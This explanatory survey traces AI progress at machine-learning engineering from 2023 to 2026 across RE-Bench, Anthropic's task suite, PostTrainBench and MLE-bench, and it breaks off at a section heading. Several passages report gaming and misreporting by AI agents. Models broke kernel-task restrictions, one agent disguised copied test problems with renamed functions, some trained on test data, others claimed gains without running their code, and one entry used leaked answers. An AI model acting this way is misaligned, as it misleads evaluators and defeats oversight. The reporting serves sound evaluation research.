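# How AI competence in machine-learning engineering and research grew from 2023 to 2026

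## What is measured, and what would count as a step?

Machine-learning engineering is the work of building, training and speeding up the models inside modern AI systems. People did nearly all of this work for most of the field's history, but since 2023 researchers have handed growing parts of it to AI systems, chiefly large language models. These are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to follow instructions. Researchers measure how well these systems do the work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and run the same benchmark on one model after another.

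Machine-learning engineering and research is a small field, but it produces better AI, so progress could in principle speed itself up once AI systems do enough of the work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI and the AI company Google DeepMind, presents a statistical method that can, among other uses, detect such an acceleration. Because of this possibility, it matters whether competence has grown gradually or in steps. People looking at the same chart often disagree about this, sometimes only because they mean different things by a step.

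### Engineering, research and the words for testing them

Engineering means making a specified thing work. Suppose a shop sorts its product photos with a small model that takes nine hours to train, and the manager wants it to take three. An engineer times each part of the program, finds that the processor sits idle while images load from disk, and rewrites the loading code. She can check whether she succeeded by timing the training again. Research means choosing questions, designing experiments and judging results, none of which can be checked just by timing a program. If the same model does badly on winter photos, someone has to decide whether to suspect the low light, the snow or the shortage of winter photos in the training data, design an experiment to distinguish these causes, and judge whether a two-point improvement is a finding or luck.

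Engineering and research overlap in practice, since many of the hours in a research project go into making things work. But a benchmark needs a scoring rule, which is much easier to write for the photo loader than for the winter puzzle, so the evidence about engineering tends to be more plentiful and stronger.

The system under test is usually an agent, meaning a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs it and reads the result. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and search procedure. One scaffold may allow a single attempt at a problem while another keeps fifty drafts and has the model improve the best of them, and the same model can score very differently in the two. Before attributing a rise in scores to better models, a reader has to check that the scaffold stayed the same, and often it did not. Ho and colleagues note that the scores they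 gathered from outside Epoch AI generally came from different scaffolds, even on the same benchmark.

A score of 40% means little by itself, so careful studies add a human baseline, which is the score or working time of skilled people on the same task. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software projects. The top five coding models scored within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench, while their reasoning scores spread over 9.1 points, so a plateau near the top of SWE-bench is not evidence that progress stopped.

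Scores can also rise without any gain in skill. Leakage means that test answers reach the agent through its training data or the task files. A data-science contest whose winning solutions have been online for years is an obvious risk. Leakage can make one model look like a large advance if its training data happened to include the answers. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task. An agent told to speed up a training program might tamper with the timer. This problem is more awkward than leakage because finding an exploit also takes some skill, so reward hacking can increase alongside real ability.

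### Three shapes of a step

A level jump is a single result far above the earlier trend, after which growth may return to its old rate. A change of slope is a lasting increase or decrease in the rate of growth. No single result has to stand out, so the change becomes visible only as results accumulate. A threshold crossing is a sudden change in what people can use a system for, and it can happen even when ability grows smoothly.

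Aircraft crossed such a threshold in 1919. Their speed and range had been rising for sixteen years, but no aeroplane could compete with ocean liners until it could fly the width of the Atlantic. The first nonstop flight raised the record speed for the crossing about fourfold. In machine-learning work, the equivalent might be the point at which an engineer can leave an agent running overnight and trust its results.

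Comparing level jumps across very different measures requires a common unit. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* uses years of progress at the earlier rate. It comes from AI Impacts, a project that searched the history of technology for abrupt advances. The size of a jump is the number of years the gain since the last record would have taken at the past rate, minus the years that actually passed. In the paper's example, a quantity had been growing by two units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new development took it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

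For a series that grows by doubling, the same rule becomes:

jump = doubling time × log₂(result ÷ value on the earlier trend)

If a series doubles every 200 days, a result at four times the trend value is two doublings ahead, so the jump is 400 days, or about 1.1 years. Counting from the last record gives the same answer. If the record stood at 60 two hundred days ago, the trend predicts 120 today. A result of 480 is three doublings above the old record, which would take 600 days at the trend rate. Subtracting the 200 days that passed leaves 400.

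The size of the jump depends heavily on the earlier rate. If the series had been doubling every 100 days, the climb from 60 to 480 would represent only 300 days of progress, and the jump would shrink to 100 days. AI Impacts computes the past rate as the average between the first and last points of a stretch of data. A researcher chooses where that stretch begins, so two careful people can get different sizes for the same jump. Partly for this reason, the project reserved the word "robust" for jumps that a researcher judged to be clear departures from an established trend. To handle changes of slope, the researchers kept the old trend after one surprising result but generally started a new one after two in a row.

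Measuring jumps in years of progress is useful here, but AI Impacts' cut-offs are too high for so fast a field. The project reported jumps of ten years or more and called those of a hundred years large, which suits ship sizes and cotton gins. In a series that doubles every 200 days, a ten-year jump would need a result more than 300,000 times the trend value. Hardly anything could qualify, though an extra year of progress arriving at once would matter a good deal to anyone planning around it.

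Subtracting the elapsed time also corrects for gaps in testing. If testers go a year without using a benchmark and then run a new model on it, the score may rise sharply, but the calculation subtracts a year of expected progress from the jump.

### Why steady gains can trace a steep curve

All this suits a quantity that can go on growing. A test score stops at 100%, and close to zero it barely moves. In between lies a steep stretch, which is steep even if nothing sudden happens to the model. The usual way to show this is to place the model's ability and the task's difficulty on one scale and let the chance of success depend on the gap between them:

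success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Equal steps of ability on either side of that point give these scores:

| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Every step in ability is the same size, yet the score rises by 7 points, then 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7. An observer might understandably report a breakthrough after seeing the score rise from 12% to 50% in two steps, or a stall after seeing only the last two steps.

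Ho and colleagues fit this curve to whole benchmarks and give each one a slope, which multiplies the gap and reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. With a slope of 3, the score goes from 5% to 95% in two steps instead of six, so scores rise abruptly on a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated ability of the leading models rose in roughly a straight line up to late 2025, by about 0.55 units a year, although the method does not assume steady growth. Individual benchmarks, meanwhile, often saturated within years or even months of their introduction. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, fits a curve of the same family to success against task length.

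Ability on such a scale is inferred, and *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding AI evaluation in an explicit theory of capability, warns against confusing it with measured accuracy. The warning has some bearing on whether a trend contains a step. Ho and colleagues can stretch or shift their scale without changing the fit, and a straight trend stays straight. But if they replaced the logistic curve with a different one, the same scores might yield an ability that speeds up or slows down. They also assume that a single number can summarize a model's ability. On a version of SWE-bench, their fit underpredicted the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and overpredicted that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model's coding skill can evidently be higher or lower than its general ability would suggest, so a smooth overall trend does not guarantee a smooth trend in machine-learning work.

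### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which smaller models failed at a task and larger ones managed it. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that other writers use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train for. Such an ability may grow gradually. Most charts in the 2022 paper plot performance against training computation, so a jump in them lies between a smaller and a larger model and need not match a jump from one month to the next.

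On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply above chance at 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a language test, when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, but Google's later and larger PaLM beat chance without changing either in the way they had proposed.

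*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that an apparent jump in ability can come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has L tokens (the digits or word fragments that a model writes one at a time) and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the rest. The average score is then about p to the power L if only fully correct answers count, while the average number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − p). For a five-digit answer, as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, but the all-or-nothing score rises by larger and larger amounts, from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%.

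When they counted wrong tokens in the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, the curves did become smooth. With a larger test set, models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above chance, a difference too small to detect with a small test. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, an exact match of the whole answer and a multiple-choice mark of 1 or 0. They also created a jump deliberately by taking small image models whose error was falling smoothly and counting only the images with an error below some cut-off.

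Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains. On six tasks, they had found that the probability models gave to the right answer improved while the scores stayed flat. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, which also appear on classification tests, where there is no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues responded by rescoring LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, a squared error on the model's probabilities, and found that the jumps disappeared.

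Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) challenged this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and plotted test results against loss, the model's average error at predicting text. On four sets of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size performed at the level of random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. On the two multiple-choice sets, the probability of the correct option began to rise at the same loss. The Brier score improved before that point, but got no better than 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability. A smoothly improving Brier score can therefore come from a model that is only learning to guess evenly, which leaves the LaMDA result open to suspicion. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually, so Du and colleagues found a change of slope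 rather than a sudden jump.

Chance can also affect whether progress looks smooth or sudden. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that differ only in size and random starting point. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well on an addition task and a group that did badly. A chart that follows one starting point across the sizes can show a smooth rise or a leap, depending on the starting point.

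The most direct evidence that sudden jumps in ability can be real comes from Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They followed models of five sizes through training, with ten random starts for each size. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right next token stayed very small and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied by chance, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Attention patterns, which govern how much a model draws on each earlier token, changed at the same time. Copying the new patterns into the earlier checkpoint produced most of the ability there too, which the choice of scoring rule cannot explain.

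So the scoring explanation covers much of the 2022 evidence, but it does not rule out sudden changes inside a model. The paper by Schaeffer and colleagues expressly leaves room for real emergence. The largest model in the 2026 experiments had 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), against 175 billion in the full GPT-3. Its task was to get a single token right, which is far from completing a machine-learning project.

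### What each view predicts for machine-learning work

None of these experiments involved an agent training a model, so applying the dispute to machine-learning work requires inference. The scoring explanation applies easily, because machine-learning jobs are long chains of steps. Suppose a job takes fifty steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of such jobs. At 98% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 61%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates the length of job that a model completes half the time. Under its assumptions, that length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%. Halving an already small error rate doubles the length of the job, so gains that look negligible on single steps can add up to exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete.

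If steady improvement alone explains the sudden rises in pass-or-fail scores, then measures with partial credit, such as the training time saved or the share of a paper's results that an agent reproduces, should rise smoothly on the same runs. The harder the task, the later its sudden rise should come. Agents should also succeed occasionally well before that rise, though a small test will often miss these successes. An agent with a true success rate of 2% has a two-in-three chance of scoring zero on a twenty-task test, and a successor with a 12% rate would then look as if it had gained a new ability.

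If some thresholds are real, partial credit should also stay flat and then jump. If agents lack one particular skill, such as distrusting results that are too good to be true, scores on every test that depends on it should jump with the same model, and the candidate jumps should share a date. Forecasts from earlier models would miss the jump. Such forecasts already have a poor record on specific tasks. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that the laws for predicting a model's loss from its size and data are well established, but that results for particular abilities are much less conclusive.

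Agents complicate both pictures. The fifty-step calculation assumes that the error rate is constant and mistakes are never corrected, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that accuracy varies over a long task and that models may correct their mistakes. The calculation no longer holds for a step where an agent reads an error message and repairs its code. Models might gain this ability abruptly, or a better scaffold might provide it without any change to the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before claiming emergence, including scoring on a continuous scale instead of by exact match, comparing at equal difficulty, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. For agents, it would also be worth keeping the scaffold fixed.

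A jump that comes only from the scoring method can still matter to the person using the system. Someone who needs a trained model by Monday gains little from an agent that completes 45 of the 50 steps. All-or-nothing scoring is right for her purposes, and the month in which the agent's success rate passes 90% is a threshold crossing, even if the underlying ability grew smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgement itself works by thresholds.

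## How do agents compare with human engineers on the same task?

The most direct way to compare an agent with a human engineer is to give both the same problem, the same machine and the same number of hours. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., METR, 2024) does this with seven machine-learning engineering problems. Its human baseline comes from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, whereas many other tests use an estimate of how long the work would take.

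### RE-Bench: seven problems and a working day

Two of the problems are to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model and to write a fast kernel (a small program that runs directly on a graphics processor) for a running-sum calculation. The third is to recover the performance a trained model has lost because its table for turning tokens into numbers is in the wrong order. The fourth is to build a language model without division or exponentials, which ordinary designs rely on. The fifth is to predict the best trade-off between model size and training steps for a large training run, using only small experiments. The last two are to turn the small GPT-2 model into a useful chatbot by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to write a scaffold that gets GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in Rust.

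Take the fine-tuning script. The expert or agent starts with a version that works but wastes time. They run it, find out where the time goes, change something and time it again, and they can repeat this until their hours run out. The new script must still do the same training, so skipping half the data is not allowed. The score depends on the logarithm of the running time. The starting script gets 0, and a strong solution that METR prepared in advance, the reference solution, gets 1:

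score = log(starting time ÷ new time) / log(starting time ÷ reference time)

Suppose the starting script takes 400 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. A script that takes 200 seconds then scores 0.5, and one that takes 50 seconds scores 1.5. The other problems use different measures, such as prediction error or the share of contest problems solved, but METR converts them all to the same scale, which lets it average them.

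The problems were hard for people too. In a full working day, 82% of expert attempts made measurable progress (a score above zero), and only 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours in total for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. An expert probably spends much of the first two hours learning unfamiliar code, which an agent can read in a minute or so.

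These hours are totals that can cover several attempts. In a best-of-k comparison, an agent makes k separate attempts and only the highest score counts, so an eight-hour budget can mean one long run or sixteen half-hour runs. Repetition helps when success depends on luck. If a half-hour run has a 5% chance of finding a good idea, the chance that at least one run finds it is 1 − 0.95^k, or 56% for sixteen runs and 96% for the 64 that fit into 32 hours. But separate runs can't build on one another, so no number of half-hour runs can complete an idea that needs three hours of groundwork. This may be why the agents gained less from extra time than the experts did.

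METR also used the best of several attempts to score human experts. The experts' 32 hours were spread across different attempts, so the figure doesn't describe one person working for four days, and the best of several experts will usually beat a typical one. Best-of-k also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt was best. Timing is enough to compare training scripts, but an employer with 64 answers to a vaguer problem would have to read through them to choose one.

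The agents in these comparisons ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, so the crossover at eight hours applies to models from late 2024. METR has since added the RE-Bench tasks to the suite it uses to estimate time horizons. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, could work for at least 16 hours. That horizon suggests that experts no longer lead at eight hours, although it covers many kinds of task and is not a RE-Bench score.

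### Anthropic's training-code speed test

Anthropic has given each model it releases the same task of this kind. The model receives a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and must make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic compares the result with an expert's solution that runs four times as fast as the original, which it considers equivalent to four to eight hours of human work.

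Anthropic publishes the results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany its models. In May 2025, it reported an average speedup of 2.993× for Claude Opus 4. Four months later, its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reported 2.8× for the same model, so the measurement varies a little, but by far less than the later gains. The value for Opus 4.5 comes from Anthropic's card for that model, and the last two come from *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card.

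| Model | Month | Average speedup | Compared with the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.8–3.0× | – |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 2.5× | lower |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 5.5× | about 2 times |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× | 3 times |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34× | 2.1 times |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× | 1.5 times |

Progress was uneven. The speedup did not improve over the summer of 2025, then tripled in the two months between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and later gains were progressively smaller in proportion. Over the whole period, the speedup doubled about every 2.6 months. At that rate, tripling should take a little over four months, so Opus 4.5 was about two months ahead of the trend. Compared with the slower growth from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, it was about four and a half months ahead. However, that earlier rate is based on only two models,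 and growth did not slow to it again afterwards. Faster growth from autumn 2025 onward fits the data at least as well as a single jump.

Speedups multiply, which is another reason for caution. Two independent changes that each make a program three times as fast make it nine times as fast together. A model that finds one more such change than its predecessor can therefore triple the score, and a steady increase in the number of changes produces exponential growth in the speedup.

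Anthropic warns against relying on the absolute multiple because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the original program takes 520 seconds, Opus 4's 3× speedup cuts that to about 173 seconds and Mythos Preview's 52× speedup cuts it to 10. If the original had taken 260 seconds, the same finished programs would count as speedups of 1.5× and 26×. Mythos Preview's program is about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's in both cases, so the comparison between models doesn't depend on the original program's speed. These figures are not forecasts of how much faster Anthropic can train its real models.

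The 4× mark represents a day or less of expert work, and an expert given a month would presumably get further, so Mythos Preview's result doesn't mean it is thirteen times as good as an expert. Anthropic calls the model superhuman at this part of research, which is fair if it means getting further than a skilled person does in a working day. The date when agents passed the expert mark depends on whether one counts average or best runs. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model whose average passed 4×, but the best runs of Opus 4 had done so about four months earlier, in May, when a user who could make several attempts and keep the fastest program would already have beaten the expert mark.

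### The other fixed-goal tasks

The speed test is one of six tasks that Anthropic built to rule out the danger that a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. A model that fails simple parts of the job clearly can't, so low scores are informative. High scores are much less informative because the tasks are short pieces of work that a junior researcher might do on any day, and the job also involves long projects and working with other people.

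Four of the remaining tasks have results for the whole period: speeding up a kernel, forecasting a time series, training a simulated four-legged robot to move, and writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language.

| Task | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speedup, best run | 100× | 49× | 109× | 252× | 190× | 399× |
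| Forecasting error, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 6.15 | 5.30 | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Robot training, best run | 1 | 0.8–1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Compiler, harder tests passed | 90% | 9% | 30% | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Progress on these tasks was less steady than on the speed test. Forecasting got worse after Sonnet 4.5 and then improved sharply with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of the four tasks. Some of this is probably chance, because three of the rows record the best result from several runs, so one lucky run can set the figure. Opus 4's best robot score, for example, was 1.25 in Anthropic's May card and 0.77 in the September one.

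The compiler is the longest task, and Anthropic equates its threshold with 40 hours of human work. It also had the largest rise between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, from 30% to 69%, in the same two months that the training speedup tripled. *Section 2* says Mythos Preview exceeds top human performance on all the tasks, but the model's 77% on the compiler is still below the threshold. That score is more consistent with *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the same system card, which reports that the model completed two of the three tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours.

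The sixth task is to write a scaffold that makes a weaker model better at a text-based game of trial and reward. The best scores were 0.475 for Opus 4.1, 0.85 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.975 for Opus 4.5. Only Opus 4.5 passed 0.9, the threshold that Anthropic equates with eight hours of work, and its average score was still below that.

Two other measures rose much more slowly over the same months. On harder SWE-bench problems, those that would take an engineer more than an hour, Opus 4 solved 39.5%, Opus 4.1 43.8%, Sonnet 4.5 45.3% and Opus 4.5 about 47%. On a second Anthropic suite, made up of self-contained research tasks with partial credit, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514 and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604. The autumn gains were therefore largest in optimizing code and building things to a fixed specification.

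Earlier results on the second suite show how much the set-up can affect scores. In the spring of 2025, Opus 4 scored 0.355, below the 0.440 of the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned its prompts mainly for the older model, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that Opus 4 was worse at research.

Anthropic stopped relying on its fixed-goal tests one after another as models passed them. The first was a METR task of finding near-duplicate lines in a large file, which Anthropic declared saturated in May 2025 after Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials (33%), above the limit of 20%. In September it considered a few of the six tasks saturated. By November it judged the whole suite saturated or close to it, and it also used a survey of its own staff in the decision on Opus 4.5. Anthropic continued to publish the scores, including those for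 all six tasks in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but could no longer use them to show that a model was safely below the danger threshold.

Two versions of the kernel task were dropped for a different reason. They restricted which optimizations a model could use, and recent models often broke the restrictions. This was partly because the scaffold included repeated prompts about whether the model could do anything more to succeed. These often led the model to add forbidden speedups, which the automatic grader accepted. Anthropic concluded that the scores measured a mixture of skill and willingness to ignore instructions.

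### Post-training a model in ten hours

In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents have to produce a better model, rather than speed up a program without changing what it produces. They start from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and carry out post-training, the further training that turns it into a useful assistant. An agent gets one base model, one target test, one H100 graphics processor, web access and ten hours. It gets no starter code or training data, and it may not train on the test questions, alter the scoring software or hand in a different model.

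In one run, Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent found a public set of coding exercises, filtered out the ones that resembled test questions, and started training on 203,178 examples. After almost six hours, the training run was 38% complete when it hit a time limit. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished the training, repaired a missing configuration file and measured a score of 28.7%. It used the remaining time for another round with 30,000 examples and reached 37.3%. The run took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

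Each agent repeats this for four base models and seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice. The human baseline is the official versions of these models, post-trained by their developers, which averaged 51.1%, against 7.5% for the untouched base models. Among Anthropic's agents, Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 17.1% and Opus 4.6 23.2%, a rise of 13 points in about six months. OpenAI's models show no such trend. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7%, GPT-5.2 21.4% and GPT-5.4 20.2%, and these differences are within the variation between repeated runs.

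The low end of this scale is easier than it looks because base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. On one set of four-option science questions, the smallest model scored 8.5%, where guessing would give 25%. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, the average score rose to 18.1% without any training. They expect reaching about 30% to be relatively easy but think approaching 50% will probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's answers. The agents rarely tried these methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and only the Claude agents ever added reinforcement learning.

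Agents beat the official versions in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scores 67%. But Google used far more computing time and was building a general assistant, while the agent was preparing for a single test. The same agent repeatedly trained on the function-calling test data, apparently because the file was labelled as training data. Runs that a checking model flags for cheating receive the base model's score, so the 89% should come from a run without cheating, though Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the checker can make mistakes.

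Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, was also flagged most often for cheating, with 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Any undetected cheating could make the trend look steeper than it is.

The choice of scaffold affected scores about as much as a generation of models did. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in the open-source OpenCode, while Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both OpenCode and Anthropic's scaffold. The time limit also mattered, as it did in RE-Bench. Agents reached 10–12% after one hour, and Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. When Rank and colleagues allowed twenty hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

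Scores have kept rising. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* puts the best agent at 27.9%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 30.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 27.5%. The base model scores 4.5% and the official version 44.8%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap. Opus 4.6 had closed just over a third in the original four-model average. The two fractions are not strictly comparable because Qwen3-4B may be easier to improve than the other base models, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one on function calling (93.5% to 84%) but was far behind on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%).

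Some further gains will come from the scaffolds around the models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by organizing the agent's search for data or by splitting the work into explicit stages for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo generates practice tasks so that developers can train the skill into the model and rely less on scaffolds.

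## How much better have agents become at Kaggle-style competitions?

METR needed 61 experts to produce the human baseline for RE-Bench. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, has far larger baselines from past contests. In a typical contest, every team gets the same training data with the answers included and has to predict the answers for test data without them. Hundreds or thousands of teams may enter, and the final ranking stays online, so researchers can run an agent on an old contest and see roughly where it would have finished.

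### The starting point in 2023

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) had 13 tasks, six of them from Kaggle. The others included improving an image classifier, training a small language model on ten million words and speeding up existing code. Many tasks came with starter code that included a simple working model. An agent succeeded if it improved on the starter code's result by at least 10%, usually with a limit of five hours and 50 actions.

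OpenAI's GPT-4 met this modest standard in only 19% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 in 16%. A 2024 revision of the paper added newer models, and the best of them, Claude 3 Opus, reached 37.5%.

Opus succeeded in all eight runs on each of two introductory Kaggle contests, one of them about predicting house prices. No model succeeded in any run on two contests from 2023. Huang and colleagues had included recent contests partly because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, so the gap could mean that the models had memorized the older ones. But a contest's age doesn't explain the results by itself, because the older contests were also beginners' exercises, and Opus succeeded in seven of eight runs on another recent contest, which involved scoring texts.

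Some agents reported an improvement without having run the changed program. Most models, with the exception of Opus, also tended to get worse results as a run went on, so extra time didn't help them.

### MLE-bench and its medals

*MLE-bench*, by Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), is a much harder test. It groups 75 past Kaggle contests by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time spent training models. There are 22 low-complexity contests (under two hours), 38 medium (two to ten hours) and 15 high (more than ten hours). The low-complexity group is also used on its own as MLE-bench Lite, which costs less to run.

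An agent gets the contest description, the data and 24 hours on a machine with one A10 graphics processor. It must train a model and hand in that model's predictions. It can check that its file has the right format but can't see its score, and it may not look up other people's solutions. MLE-bench then awards a medal if the predictions would have placed high enough in the human ranking. The cut-offs are Kaggle's own and depend on how many teams took part:

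| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

To win bronze, an agent has to finish 200th or better in a contest with 2,000 teams, or 24th or better in one with 60. The headline score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. A score near 100% would be extraordinary for a person, since Chan and colleagues found only nine people who had ever won medals in that many contests.

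The comparison with people is approximate because Kaggle often keeps the test answers private even after a contest ends. For those contests, Chan and colleagues usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set, then ranked the agent's score on it against the scores people had earned on the original test set. They checked that sample submissions scored similarly on both, but where hundreds of teams have nearly the same score, a slightly easier test set can move an entry far up the ranking. People also had weeks or months to work on a contest, and agents can use methods invented since it ran.

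The error can be large. *KompeteAI* (2025) submitted the predictions of several agents to Kaggle itself. R&D-Agent, a scaffold running on OpenAI's o1-preview, earned medals in 27% of contests under MLE-bench's scoring but 13% on Kaggle, and in only 7% under both. These percentages appear to be four, two and one of 15 contests, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but every comparable system did worse on Kaggle. MLE-bench scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents with one another than with people.

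### The record from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI maintains a public leaderboard where other developers submit their results. The table shows the main record scores, with the medal rate for each group of contests.

| Date | Scaffold | Main model | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 36% | 8% | 12% | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 31.6% |
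| July 2025 | Neo | undisclosed | 48% | 30% | 24% | 34.2% |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 62% | 26% | 24% | 36.4% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 37% | 33% | 43.6% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 65% | 46% | 31% | 48.4% |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 58% | 40% | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 59% | 40% | 61.3% |
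| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 58% | 42% | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray (used leaked answers) | four models | 91% | 73% | 71% | 77.8% |

The record took eleven months to rise from 17% to 36%, then less than four months to reach 61%. Both rises equal almost exactly one unit on the logistic curve's ability scale, so progress on that scale was about three times as fast in the second period. The curve's steep middle therefore doesn't explain the speedup.

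More frequent attempts may explain part of the gain. Developers submitted ten entries between October 2025 and early January 2026, compared with seven in the whole year before, and the best of many entries tends to score higher than the best of a few. Two-thirds of the gain after September came from the medium-complexity contests.

Medals are also all-or-nothing. *AIRA_2* (2026) recommends using percentile rank as well, which gives 100 for first place and 0 for last, so that narrowly missing bronze still earns some credit. On a 30-contest subset, the agent FM-Agent 2.0 won medals in 61% of its runs but had an average percentile rank of only about 70. If its medal-winning runs averaged the 95th percentile, the others must have averaged about the 30th, so they were evidently not all near misses.

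### How much came from the models?

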